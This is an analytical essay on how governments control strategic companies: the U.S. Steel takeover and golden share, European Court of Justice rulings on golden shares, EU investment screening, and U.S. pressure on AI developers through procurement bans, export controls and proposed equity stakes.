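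CFIUS concluded that Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel threatened national security, but its members could not agree on what conditions would address the threat. It referred the case to President Biden on 23 December 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025). He blocked the deal 11 days later. His order repeats the findings that the statute requires and does not specify what Nippon Steel might do to threaten national security.

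In *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition*, Biden (2025) argued that a strong steel industry under American ownership was a national security priority and essential to supply chains. He wanted U.S. Steel to remain "American-owned, American-operated, by American union steelworkers". He mentioned that the committee had found a risk but not that its members disagreed about how to deal with it.

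The companies sued three days after the order. They alleged constitutional violations and unlawful political influence (Simpson Thacher, 2025). Their case might have tested how much the right to rebut evidence protects companies when a president has already announced his opposition, but the deal went ahead before any court ruled.

The deal survived partly because CFIUS gave the companies more time. Biden's order required them to abandon the takeover within 30 days unless CFIUS extended the deadline. Bloomberg's *US Extends Deadline for Nippon Steel to End US Steel Bid* (2025) reported on 12 January that CFIUS had moved it from 2 February to 18 June. The extension allowed Trump, who took office on 20 January, to reconsider the decision. In April he ordered the committee to review the deal from the beginning, and in June he cleared it under the same statute.

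Trump's defenders can fairly say that he approved a different deal from the one Biden blocked. Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion, put American citizens on the board and in key management jobs, and maintain production in the United States. It also accepted the golden share. Section 721 allows the government to approve a deal on conditions, so refusing a deal and then approving it on better terms is how the law is supposed to work. The companies had already revised their proposals before Biden's decision, but he may reasonably have thought the revisions were too weak.

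This defence explains Trump's change of mind better than it explains why he and Biden reached different decisions. Biden's main objection was to foreign ownership, and no promise about investment or directors could have met it, because Nippon Steel would still own the company. Trump came to accept foreign ownership if the government could control some of the company's decisions. The two presidents disagreed about what national security requires, and Section 721 allowed a president to act on either view.

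None of this proves that either president was captured. Biden issued his order after the election, when he had no more votes to win for himself, though he had committed during the campaign to opposing the deal and may have wanted to keep his word to the union. Trump also opposed the deal while seeking votes and approved it afterwards. Electoral motives could explain his change of position, but the improved terms could explain it equally well.

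### Can anyone challenge the golden share?

Section 721 does not mention golden shares, but it lets CFIUS make "any agreement or condition" with the companies to reduce a security risk from the deal. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that earlier agreements were ordinary contracts, but argues that nothing in this wording stops the government from asking for a share or a company from offering one. It adds that the government could not force a company to hand one over, because the company could abandon the deal.

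*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that the bar on judicial review protects the president's findings and orders but not the terms of an agreement with CFIUS, so a court could ask whether those terms resolve the security concern. But the government would usually win because it defines that concern. The comment also considers two constitutional objections and finds no sign that the share forces U.S. Steel to give up a constitutional right or that the procedure was unfair.

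A challenger's best argument may be that some of the vetoes have little to do with foreign ownership. A veto over moving production abroad clearly responds to a risk from a foreign buyer, but the link is weaker for a veto over cuts to base salaries, which an American owner might also want to make. A challenger could also question the share's permanence, because the statute tells officials to review old agreements periodically and end or change them when the threat no longer requires them. The statute also has CFIUS or a lead agency enforce agreements, whereas U.S. Steel's charter gives the power of consent to Trump or his designee. The government could answer that the words "any agreement or condition" are broad enough to cover all of this.

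The larger obstacle is finding a plaintiff. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel agreed to the share and got the deal they wanted. Customers might dislike the veto over low prices, but they would first have to persuade a court that they had a right to sue. Lawfare expects a lawsuit eventually if the government regularly demands shares in return for permits or contracts. Until then, it argues, any limit on the practice would have to come from Congress.

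### TikTok and the question of content

Trump's 2020 order against ByteDance concerned Musical.ly, a video app that the company had bought and merged into TikTok. TikTok sued, arguing that CFIUS had exceeded its powers and taken property unconstitutionally, but no court settled those arguments. The government never enforced the order.

Congress then passed a separate law in 2024 that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or lose access to American app stores. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or secretly influence which videos they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the danger to data rather than the fear about content.

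Trump put off enforcing this law too. Mondaq's *Foreign Investment into the United States* reports that, after several extensions, ByteDance spun off a separate American company in 2026 to run TikTok in the United States, and that this resolved the security concerns. Whether a change of owner also settles the concern about content depends on who controls the system that recommends videos.

The American government asked for TikTok to have a different owner, rather than for a say over its editors, which the Chinese state sought at ByteDance's Beijing unit. This is a less direct way to influence what people watch, but if a president can decide whether a sale is acceptable and how long the company has to arrange one, he can favour buyers who will treat him kindly. The new owners would then have a reason to please him even without any clause about content. The delays show that a president can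 also choose not to act. Each extension was valuable to TikTok, and only the president could be relied on to grant the next one.

### Does politics predict the outcome?

The 11 presidential orders are too few to show how free a president is to block a foreign acquisition. Trump issued six of them, but he served when concern about Chinese technology was rising in both parties. Biden blocked no deal in his first three years, although CFIUS received more notices in each of those years than in 2025. His administration may not have been lenient, because the committee could also impose conditions or persuade companies to abandon deals.

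The committee's decisions provide more cases, and they do change with an administration's priorities. CFIUS imposed conditions on about 18 percent of notices in 2023 but only 12 percent in 2025. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found a marked change at the Justice Department, which usually leads reviews of businesses that hold sensitive personal data. The department sought conditions in only 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal year 2025. Covington attributes this partly to new leadership, partly to a policy of treating investors without Chinese ties more leniently, and perhaps to a new programme that protects data in other ways.

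A change like that is ordinary politics, since voters chose a government with different policies. Under capture, a president would treat deals that helped the president's donors or threatened jobs in a closely contested state differently from other deals with similar risks. To test for that, researchers would need to see the approvals as well as the refusals, as they would with golden shares. But Section 721 keeps the companies' filings confidential, so most of the details are available to Congress and not to the public.

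## What limits has the European Court of Justice set on golden shares?

The European Court of Justice, which interprets European Union law, judges whether a government had a good security reason for blocking a takeover, while American courts cannot judge a president's security reasons for blocking a foreign takeover. Since 2002 it has ruled against golden shares or similar powers in France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Portugal. Belgium kept its golden shares because the minister could use them only to protect energy policy, had to act within a deadline, and had to defend the decision in court if the company appealed.

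### Why equal treatment is no defence

The EU treaties ban restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between member states and other countries. Buying shares is a movement of capital, whether the investor wants control of the company or only a return. *Commission v France* (2002), a European Court of Justice case, concerned the French state's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. France argued that its rules applied to French and foreign investors alike. The court answered that a rule that discourages investors from other member states is a restriction even if it discourages local investors just as much.

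Suppose Calder Forge is in an EU country, and a Dutch fund and a local fund each consider buying a tenth of the company. Both know the minister can make it keep a plant that loses £20 million a year, so neither buys. The minister has treated them equally, but her veto has still deterred a cross-border investment.

In the 2002 cases, the court's adviser, an advocate general whose opinion does not bind the judges, took a more lenient view than the court did and recommended upholding the French, Belgian and Portuguese rules. According to the court's summary of his opinion, he thought that rules which treat everyone alike do not in themselves break the treaty, though a government might break it by how it applies them.

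His approach would have made capture much harder to control. A company would have had to wait for an improper refusal and then challenge it, and a minister who applied pressure by telephone might never have issued one. The court instead examines the power itself, so the European Commission, which brings most of these cases, does not have to prove that anyone abused it. For example, the Commission could sue Belgium even though Belgium had never used its golden shares when it first answered the Commission in 1998.

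This gives judges a lot of influence over a political question. *Turn of the Tide*, a commentary on the 2002 judgments, notes that the EU's political institutions and the member states had long been deadlocked over legislation on the same issue. It concludes that the court has severely cut back governments' power to regulate market transactions for themselves. Voters who want their government to keep a say over the national oil company may reasonably object. But the court accepted that governments may need some influence over privatised companies that provide public or strategic services, and asked them to justify how they keep it.

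### The court's test

Once the court finds a restriction, the government has to justify it. The 2002 judgments set out five requirements:

1. **A legitimate public interest.** Energy supplies in a crisis are one example. If the government relies on public security, it needs a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.
2. **Suitability.** The veto must be able to protect that interest.
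3. **Necessity.** The veto must go no further than the aim requires. If it would be enough for investors to report a purchase afterwards, the government may not make them ask first.
4. **Precise criteria known in advance.** Companies and investors must be able to tell when the government might refuse.
5. **Access to a court.** Anyone the veto affects must have a legal remedy.

The second and third requirements together make up the proportionality test. The court often treats failure to meet the fourth as evidence of failure to meet the third, because a power without criteria can be used in cases unrelated to its aim.

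Calder's golden share would probably fail the fourth requirement. The army's need for armour plate is a legitimate interest, and keeping Eastmoor open might be the only way to meet it. But the articles let the minister refuse for any reason, so investors cannot tell whether a refusal is meant to secure the army's supply or to win votes in a marginal constituency.

A government can also try to justify a veto by the jobs it saves. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the court considered a Greek law that let the labour ministry refuse to authorise mass dismissals. The ministry had used this power against a cement company that wanted to close a plant. The court accepted that protecting workers and employment is a legitimate aim, but it rejected "the interests of the national economy" as a ground for refusal and found the law's other criteria too vague. A minister could therefore defend a veto over plant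 closures as a way to protect workers, but only under much more precise rules than Calder's.

### The Belgian and French vetoes compared

The European Court of Justice decided *Commission v Belgium* on 4 June 2002, the same day as the French case. It concerned golden shares in the pipeline company SNTC and the gas company Distrigaz. Both governments said they were protecting energy supplies, and the court accepted that aim, but the outcome of each case depended on how the government had written its powers.

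France had two powers over Elf. An investor needed the economy minister's approval before its holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. The minister could also oppose the sale of a majority of the capital in four named subsidiaries, or its use as security for a loan. The table lists these powers separately because the court rejected both, although the second looks much like the Belgian one.

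| Clause | Belgium: pipelines and other strategic assets | France: large holdings in Elf | France: Elf's four subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it worked | The minister could oppose a decision; the company needed no approval | The investor needed approval first | The minister could oppose a decision |
| What it covered | Transfers, loans secured on the assets or changes in their use, and related board decisions | Any investor passing a threshold, whatever its plans | Transfers, or loans secured on the shares |
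| Ground for refusal | Harm to the national interest in energy, or conflict with energy policy | "The national interest" | No condition limiting the minister |
| Deadline | 21 days for asset transactions; 4 and then 8 working days for board decisions | None in the court's account | None in the court's account |
| Reasons | Formal statement required, according to Belgium | None in the court's account | None in the court's account |
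| Court review | Appeal to the Conseil d'État, Belgium's highest administrative court | Not part of the court's reasoning | Not part of the court's reasoning |
| Result | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Under the Belgian rules, the company could go ahead if the minister did nothing by the deadline, whereas Calder's minister can keep Eastmoor open by leaving a letter unanswered.

For example, suppose Distrigaz's board made a decision on a Monday, at a meeting to which the government's two representatives were invited. The representatives had no vote, but they had until Friday to ask the minister to annul the decision, and their request suspended it. The minister then had eight working days to act. If the minister did not annul the decision, it became final on the Wednesday of the third week, 16 days after the meeting.

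The French veto over the subsidiaries covered named assets and required no prior approval, but the Court still ruled against it because nothing limited the minister's reasons for using it. This shows that the limit on the minister's reasons was the most important of the Belgian clauses. A short list of reserved decisions is therefore not enough, because a company can learn from it which decisions a minister may block, but not why she would block them.

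France argued that in a severe crisis it would have to requisition Elf's foreign oil, and that it could do so only if Elf's headquarters stayed in France. That may have justified stopping a buyer from moving the company abroad, but the rules also let the minister refuse a buyer who promised to keep the headquarters in Paris. The court said that investors had no indication of when the minister would approve or refuse a purchase.

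In February 1999, France had offered a narrower draft decree that would have required investors to get approval only where their holdings "might threaten to disrupt France's supplies of petroleum products". The Commission considered this inadequate, and France was still using the old wording when the case reached the court. The draft was much closer to the Belgian rules, so France might have kept some of its veto by adopting it along with deadlines and a duty to give reasons.

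### Did Belgium deserve to win?

The Belgian criteria were less precise than the Court's ruling suggests. The decrees let the minister act if he thought a transaction harmed "the national interest in the energy sector", which is the French wording with the energy sector added. The government also wrote the energy policy that board decisions had to respect. A minister who wanted to favour a friendly buyer could have found some support in a broad policy document.

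The duty to give reasons also had a weak basis. It does not appear in the clauses quoted in the judgment. Belgium told the court that the minister had to give formal reasons and that companies could appeal. The Commission did not contradict this, and the court relied on both points.

The Commission proposed less restrictive ways to protect supplies, such as long-term gas contracts, more varied suppliers and licences for gas companies. The court doubted that these measures would let a government react quickly enough in an emergency. It also thought that detailed standards for every gas company would be more restrictive than a right to oppose a few decisions. This supports giving a minister discretion, but only if she has to explain her decision to a judge.

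Belgian law also had a safeguard that the court did not discuss. The state needed the legislature's authorisation to transfer each share, and the special rights lasted only while the state owned it. At BAE, by contrast, a minister can end the government's veto by letter.

### What the later cases added

In *Commission v Spain* (2003), the court considered rules that required government approval for major decisions at five privatised groups. It accepted that oil, electricity and telecommunications could involve public security, but found that Spain's rules for those companies lacked adequate criteria. It rejected the public security argument for Tabacalera, a tobacco company, and Argentaria, a group of ordinary commercial banks, so being large or formerly state-owned does not make a company strategic.

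*Commission v United Kingdom*, decided the same day, concerned the airports operator BAA. BAA's articles of association required the government's consent to sell certain airports and barred any investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. Britain argued that these were ordinary terms of company law, which investors accepted when they bought the shares. The court disagreed because the government had used its public powers to put the terms in the articles. The court also rejected Germany's argument that the Volkswagen Law was a private settlement.

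*Commission v Netherlands* (2006) concerned the Dutch government's golden shares in KPN and TPG, the postal company later called TNT. The court said that a veto over management decisions can deter even a small investor with no interest in running the company, because its use may lower the share price. It accepted that the Netherlands could protect the universal postal service, but TPG's golden share also covered decisions unrelated to that service. The government did not have to explain its decisions, which made it hard for a court to review them.

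Italy responded to the earlier cases by publishing criteria in 2004 for using its powers over companies such as the energy groups Eni and Enel. The criteria referred to serious dangers, such as an energy shortage or a threat to public health. In *Commission v Italy* (2009), the court still found them too general because they did not specify the concrete circumstances in which the government would use each power. Companies' right to appeal to an Italian court did not solve this problem, because judges need a reasonably clear rule to apply.

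### The Portugal Telecom judgment

The European Court of Justice decided the Portugal Telecom (PT) case on 8 July 2010, eight days after the government blocked the Vivo sale. The court's official summary, *Das Halten von „golden shares“ an Portugal Telecom durch den portugiesischen Staat* (2010), sets out the reasoning in three steps.

The court first considered how the state's 500 special shares affected investors. Many important decisions at PT needed a majority of the votes attached to those shares, including whether to allow a purchase of more than 10 percent of PT's capital and what general policy to set on its holdings in other companies. An investor therefore could not gain influence in proportion to its investment, and one that wanted only a return had to consider that the state's refusal to approve a decision might lower the share price. Any change to the articles of association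 also needed the state's votes, so the other shareholders could not remove the veto without its agreement.

Portugal justified its golden shares by arguing that the country needed a working telephone network in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack. The court agreed that this could be a matter of public security. But Portugal did not explain how holding the shares would help, according to Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal*. A golden share might stop a hostile buyer from taking over the network, but Portugal would have had to make that argument and show why a telecommunications law could not do the same.

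Finally, the court looked for conditions on the use of the veto. Portuguese law allowed the state to create special shares only where the national interest required it. That condition applied only when PT adopted its articles in 1995. Neither the law nor the articles set out when the government could use the shares afterwards, so a government could create a veto for a good reason and use it fifteen years later for an unrelated one.

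The court ruled without examining the government's motives at Vivo, which is the main advantage of its method. The Commission only had to show that PT's rules would have let any prime minister refuse for any reason, whereas prosecutors have spent more than a decade trying to prove that Sócrates took bribes. Agence Europe's *State's special rights in EDP are illegal* (2010) reports that the court reached the same result that November on Portugal's golden shares in its main electricity company.

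### How much did the rulings change?

Governments usually kept their vetoes for years while the cases went on. The Commission first wrote to France in May 1998 and to Belgium that July, and the judgments came about four years later. By then Elf had become part of TotalFinaElf, so the ruling came too late to help anyone who had wanted to buy it as an independent company. France did comply, and Agence Europe's *New infringement procedure against Portugal (foreign investments)* (2003) reports that the Commission closed the French case in May 2003 but had to remind Portugal to obey another of the 2002 judgments, on foreign investment in privatised companies.

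The case about PT took even longer. *Comissão Europeia refere Portugal para o Tribunal de Justiça* (2008), which reproduces a Commission statement, traces the dispute back to 2005. The Commission went to court in 2008 and won in 2010. Portugal gave up its special rights in July 2011, partly because of the judgment. The terms of the country's €78 billion bailout also required it, as Perdigao (2011) explains in *Golden Shares in PT Officially Revoked*.

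A ruling that a veto right is unlawful also does not automatically undo vetoes already cast. Connectivity Business News noted that the judgment left open whether it applied to Portugal's veto of the Vivo sale the previous week. Telecompaper's *Portugal govt blocks Vivo sale to Telefonica* had reported on the veto when the court was expected to rule within days, so the government knew the risk when it used the share. It faced little legal risk because, although a state that loses must comply without delay, the court normally cannot fine it until the Commission sues a second time.

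The government could also keep bargaining after it lost. It said it would respect the ruling while protecting national interests, and City A.M.'s *PT’s golden shares ruled illegal by EU* reported that some analysts expected it to seek concessions from Telefónica. A company that needs an answer this month may make a concession rather than wait for a judgment that could take years.

The treaties also leave more room for defence. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of arms. Calder's minister might rely on this to keep an armour-plate factory, but she could not use it for a garden-tool plant. The court can still check whether a government has misused the exception. The court has no such role in Britain, which left the EU in 2020. Britain's golden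 share in Royal Mail, created in 2025 without criteria, a deadline or a duty to give reasons, would have had little chance of passing the court's test.

### From golden shares to investment screening

European governments now rely more on screening laws, under which officials review foreign investments in sensitive industries. When the EU's first regulation on screening entered into force in April 2019, 14 member states had no screening system, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. The regulation helped governments share information but did not require them to screen investments.

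Screening laws have a practical advantage for governments because they also cover companies founded after the law is passed, whereas a government usually has to create a golden share during a privatisation or a takeover. But a screening law would not help Calder's minister to keep Eastmoor open.

Screening laws also differ from the French golden share in singling out foreign buyers. The golden share applied to everyone, and the court still rejected it. EU law allows governments to single out foreign buyers mainly when they come from outside the EU. These investors have some protection under the rules on free movement of capital, but a company from outside the EU generally can't rely on freedom of establishment, the right to set up or take over a business in another member state.

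*Xella Magyarország* (2023) concerned how broadly a government could define "foreign". Xella, a Hungarian maker of building materials, wanted to buy a Hungarian company that quarried gravel, sand and clay. Xella belonged to a German company, whose Luxembourg parent belonged to a company in Bermuda. The Hungarian minister blocked the purchase because of the Bermudan owner and the need to secure raw materials for construction.

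The court ruled that the 2019 regulation did not cover the purchase, since the buyer was an EU company and nobody had shown that it was an artificial vehicle for avoiding screening. Xella could therefore rely on freedom of establishment. The court then applied much the same security test as in the golden share cases. It did not accept that a local gravel supply was a fundamental interest of society in the way oil, gas or telecommunications can be. The quarry produced about 0.5% of Hungary's output of these materials.

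Under the ruling, a government cannot avoid the court's review by moving its veto from a company's articles to a screening law, at least when the buyer is an EU company. The ruling also gave governments a reason to change the regulation. Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* (2026) lists gaps in the definition of a foreign investor among the problems that led to the reform.

### The 2026 regulation

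The EU has adopted a replacement, Regulation 2026/1386. Parliament approved it on 19 May 2026 by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026). The member states' governments approved it in the Council on 8 June, and it entered into force on 16 July, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Its rules will apply from 17 January 2028, which gives member states 18 months to prepare.

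Every member state will then have to screen foreign investments in a minimum list of sectors. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) says the list includes military equipment, critical raw materials, energy, transport, digital infrastructure and artificial intelligence. The rules also cover foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU, as Xella's owner did. But a regulation can't override the treaties, so a government that blocks such a purchase should still expect a court to ask whether the threat is serious.

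The EU's procedure for screening foreign investment is closer to the one for Belgium's golden shares than to France's. Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) reports that the first phase of a review may last at most 45 calendar days and that a second may follow. Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) says investors will get new procedural safeguards and more transparency.

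National governments will still make the final decisions, and no central EU authority will be able to overrule a captured minister. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026) predicts that substantial differences between countries will remain. If a foreign company and a local one both bid for a European AI developer, the minister could use a screening law to block only the foreign bid. To win in court, the foreign bidder might have to show that the minister's security reason was too weak, and its rival could own the developer before the judges ruled.

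## How have governments already put pressure on AI developers?

By early December 2026, the U.S. government had already put pressure on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, without holding a share in it. It had barred military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work and had required the company to get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. No U.S. golden share had been reported in any frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. China, by contrast, holds special shares in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, which also develop AI.

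### Who has proposed a stake, and would it carry a veto?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He spoke about sharing the profits, and The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) quotes him saying the public "essentially becomes a partner". These remarks don't suggest that he wanted a veto.

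OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake became public four weeks later. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed that other developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, put the same percentage into a shared government fund. The fund would be modeled on Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays dividends. Altman's proposal did not include board seats, as *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) noted, and nobody has reported that it included a veto.

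The offer has not led to an announced deal. The government acquired its Intel stake under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the offer only as something Altman had discussed in July.

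Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, has proposed a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), that would make AI companies hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. It covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including revenue from data centres and robotics as well as AI models, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and use those votes to elect as many directors as possible to each company's board.

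With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone, because an ordinary resolution needs more than half. The bill does not list a separate veto among the commission's powers. Shareholders seldom vote on whether to release an AI model, so the board seats would probably matter more. The commission's directors would have to promote aims such as public safety and worker welfare, even at the expense of the company's profits. Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

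The text of the bill on the website of Sen. Bernie Sanders's office has several safeguards that the golden share in U.S. Steel lacks:

- The president must choose commissioners from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate must confirm them.
- No more than four of the seven may belong to one party.
- The president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
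- The commission must publish its votes at least every quarter.

These safeguards would be weaker if one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House would write the other three, so all seven would come from the president's party. Only the limit on how many members can belong to one party would then force the president to appoint anyone from outside it.

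Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders would have to introduce it again, and Trump could veto it.

### The government's influence at Nvidia

Trump has since turned his attention to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Its board had removed Jensen Huang as chief executive but reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls the White House's role in his return "instrumental". Trump then said he had thought about taking a stake in the company. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that Nvidia did not need government aid, and Trump had not raised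 a stake with the company by 1 December, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

If the White House did change the board's mind, it influenced the choice of a chief executive, a decision the president cannot veto even under the U.S. Steel charter. Trump also personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. A White House spokesman said that outside institutions manage his investments and denied any conflict of interest. Trump may simply have thought, as he said, that Huang was important to America's lead over China, but his shares give him a financial interest in who runs Nvidia.

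### Four kinds of pressure without a share

The government has used its powers as a customer and a regulator, and in one case it simply asked.

| Case | Legal basis | Who decided | Stated reason | Developer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | The president's authority over federal purchasing | Trump; agencies apply it | Federal AI should be truthful and politically neutral | Each supplier can accept the terms or not sell | New terms in federal contracts |
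| Supply-chain designations, March 2026 | Two procurement statutes | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Anthropic's limits on Claude put military systems at risk | Sued in two courts | One struck down, one upheld |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | None in his letter | Disabled two models for everyone and objected | Lifted after 18 days |
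| Release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None that required OpenAI to comply | The White House | The model's advanced capabilities | Agreed | Limited release to selected partners |

The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay for the system's removal.

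The order does not regulate what companies sell to customers outside the government. But a developer may not want to pay for a separate government version, so it might change the model that everyone uses. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so a developer could reasonably expect officials to look harder for left-wing than right-wing bias.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

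Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department but did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

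Four days later, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic would have lost one customer if the department had only cancelled the contract, but the order also affected its sales to military contractors.

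Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The results differed largely because the statutes define the risk differently.

Section 3252 is a statute about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract did not fit that description. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

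The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation two to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic, whatever its motive, manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva).

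The majority's reading could apply to many other companies, since major AI developers all train their models to refuse some requests. The secretary would still have to find that removing a company's products was necessary before treating it as a supply-chain risk, but would not have to show that the company meant any harm.

Anthropic's FASCSA designation remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains, so defence contractors still have to comply with it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported that the California ruling was keeping the ban lifted, but that is true only of the designation under Section 3252.

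In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

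### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The two models use the same underlying system. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to far fewer customers.

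The export rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Treating access to a model over the internet as an export was new, and no court has ruled on it in this case.

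The government seems to have been concerned about a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces it to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. The jailbreak might have let attackers use Fable 5 to break into computer systems. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

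On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but did not extend the exemption to Fable 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had still not explained publicly why it imposed them.

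While the controls lasted, they worked much like a golden share. Anthropic needed written consent from Lutnick, the same official who had telephoned U.S. Steel about Granite City, and he had set no deadline for lifting the requirement. This time, though, he had to cite a statute and put the restriction in writing, so outsiders know its date, its terms and who signed it.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

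The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on new models, but it did not oblige OpenAI to agree to the request.

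OpenAI seems to have described the arrangement slightly differently. Mondaq quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, as saying on 26 June that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. If OpenAI only told officials who the partners were, it kept control of the release, but if officials could remove a company from the list, they had an informal veto over OpenAI's customers. The developer called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release "in the coming weeks".

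In early July, OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares worth about $42.6 billion with the US government. At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, Axios reported. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. The dispute over OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, gave the company another reason to please the administration, but it cannot be the only cause of the offer, because Altman first raised the idea in early 2025.

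### Does the White House accord include a right of consent?

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court.

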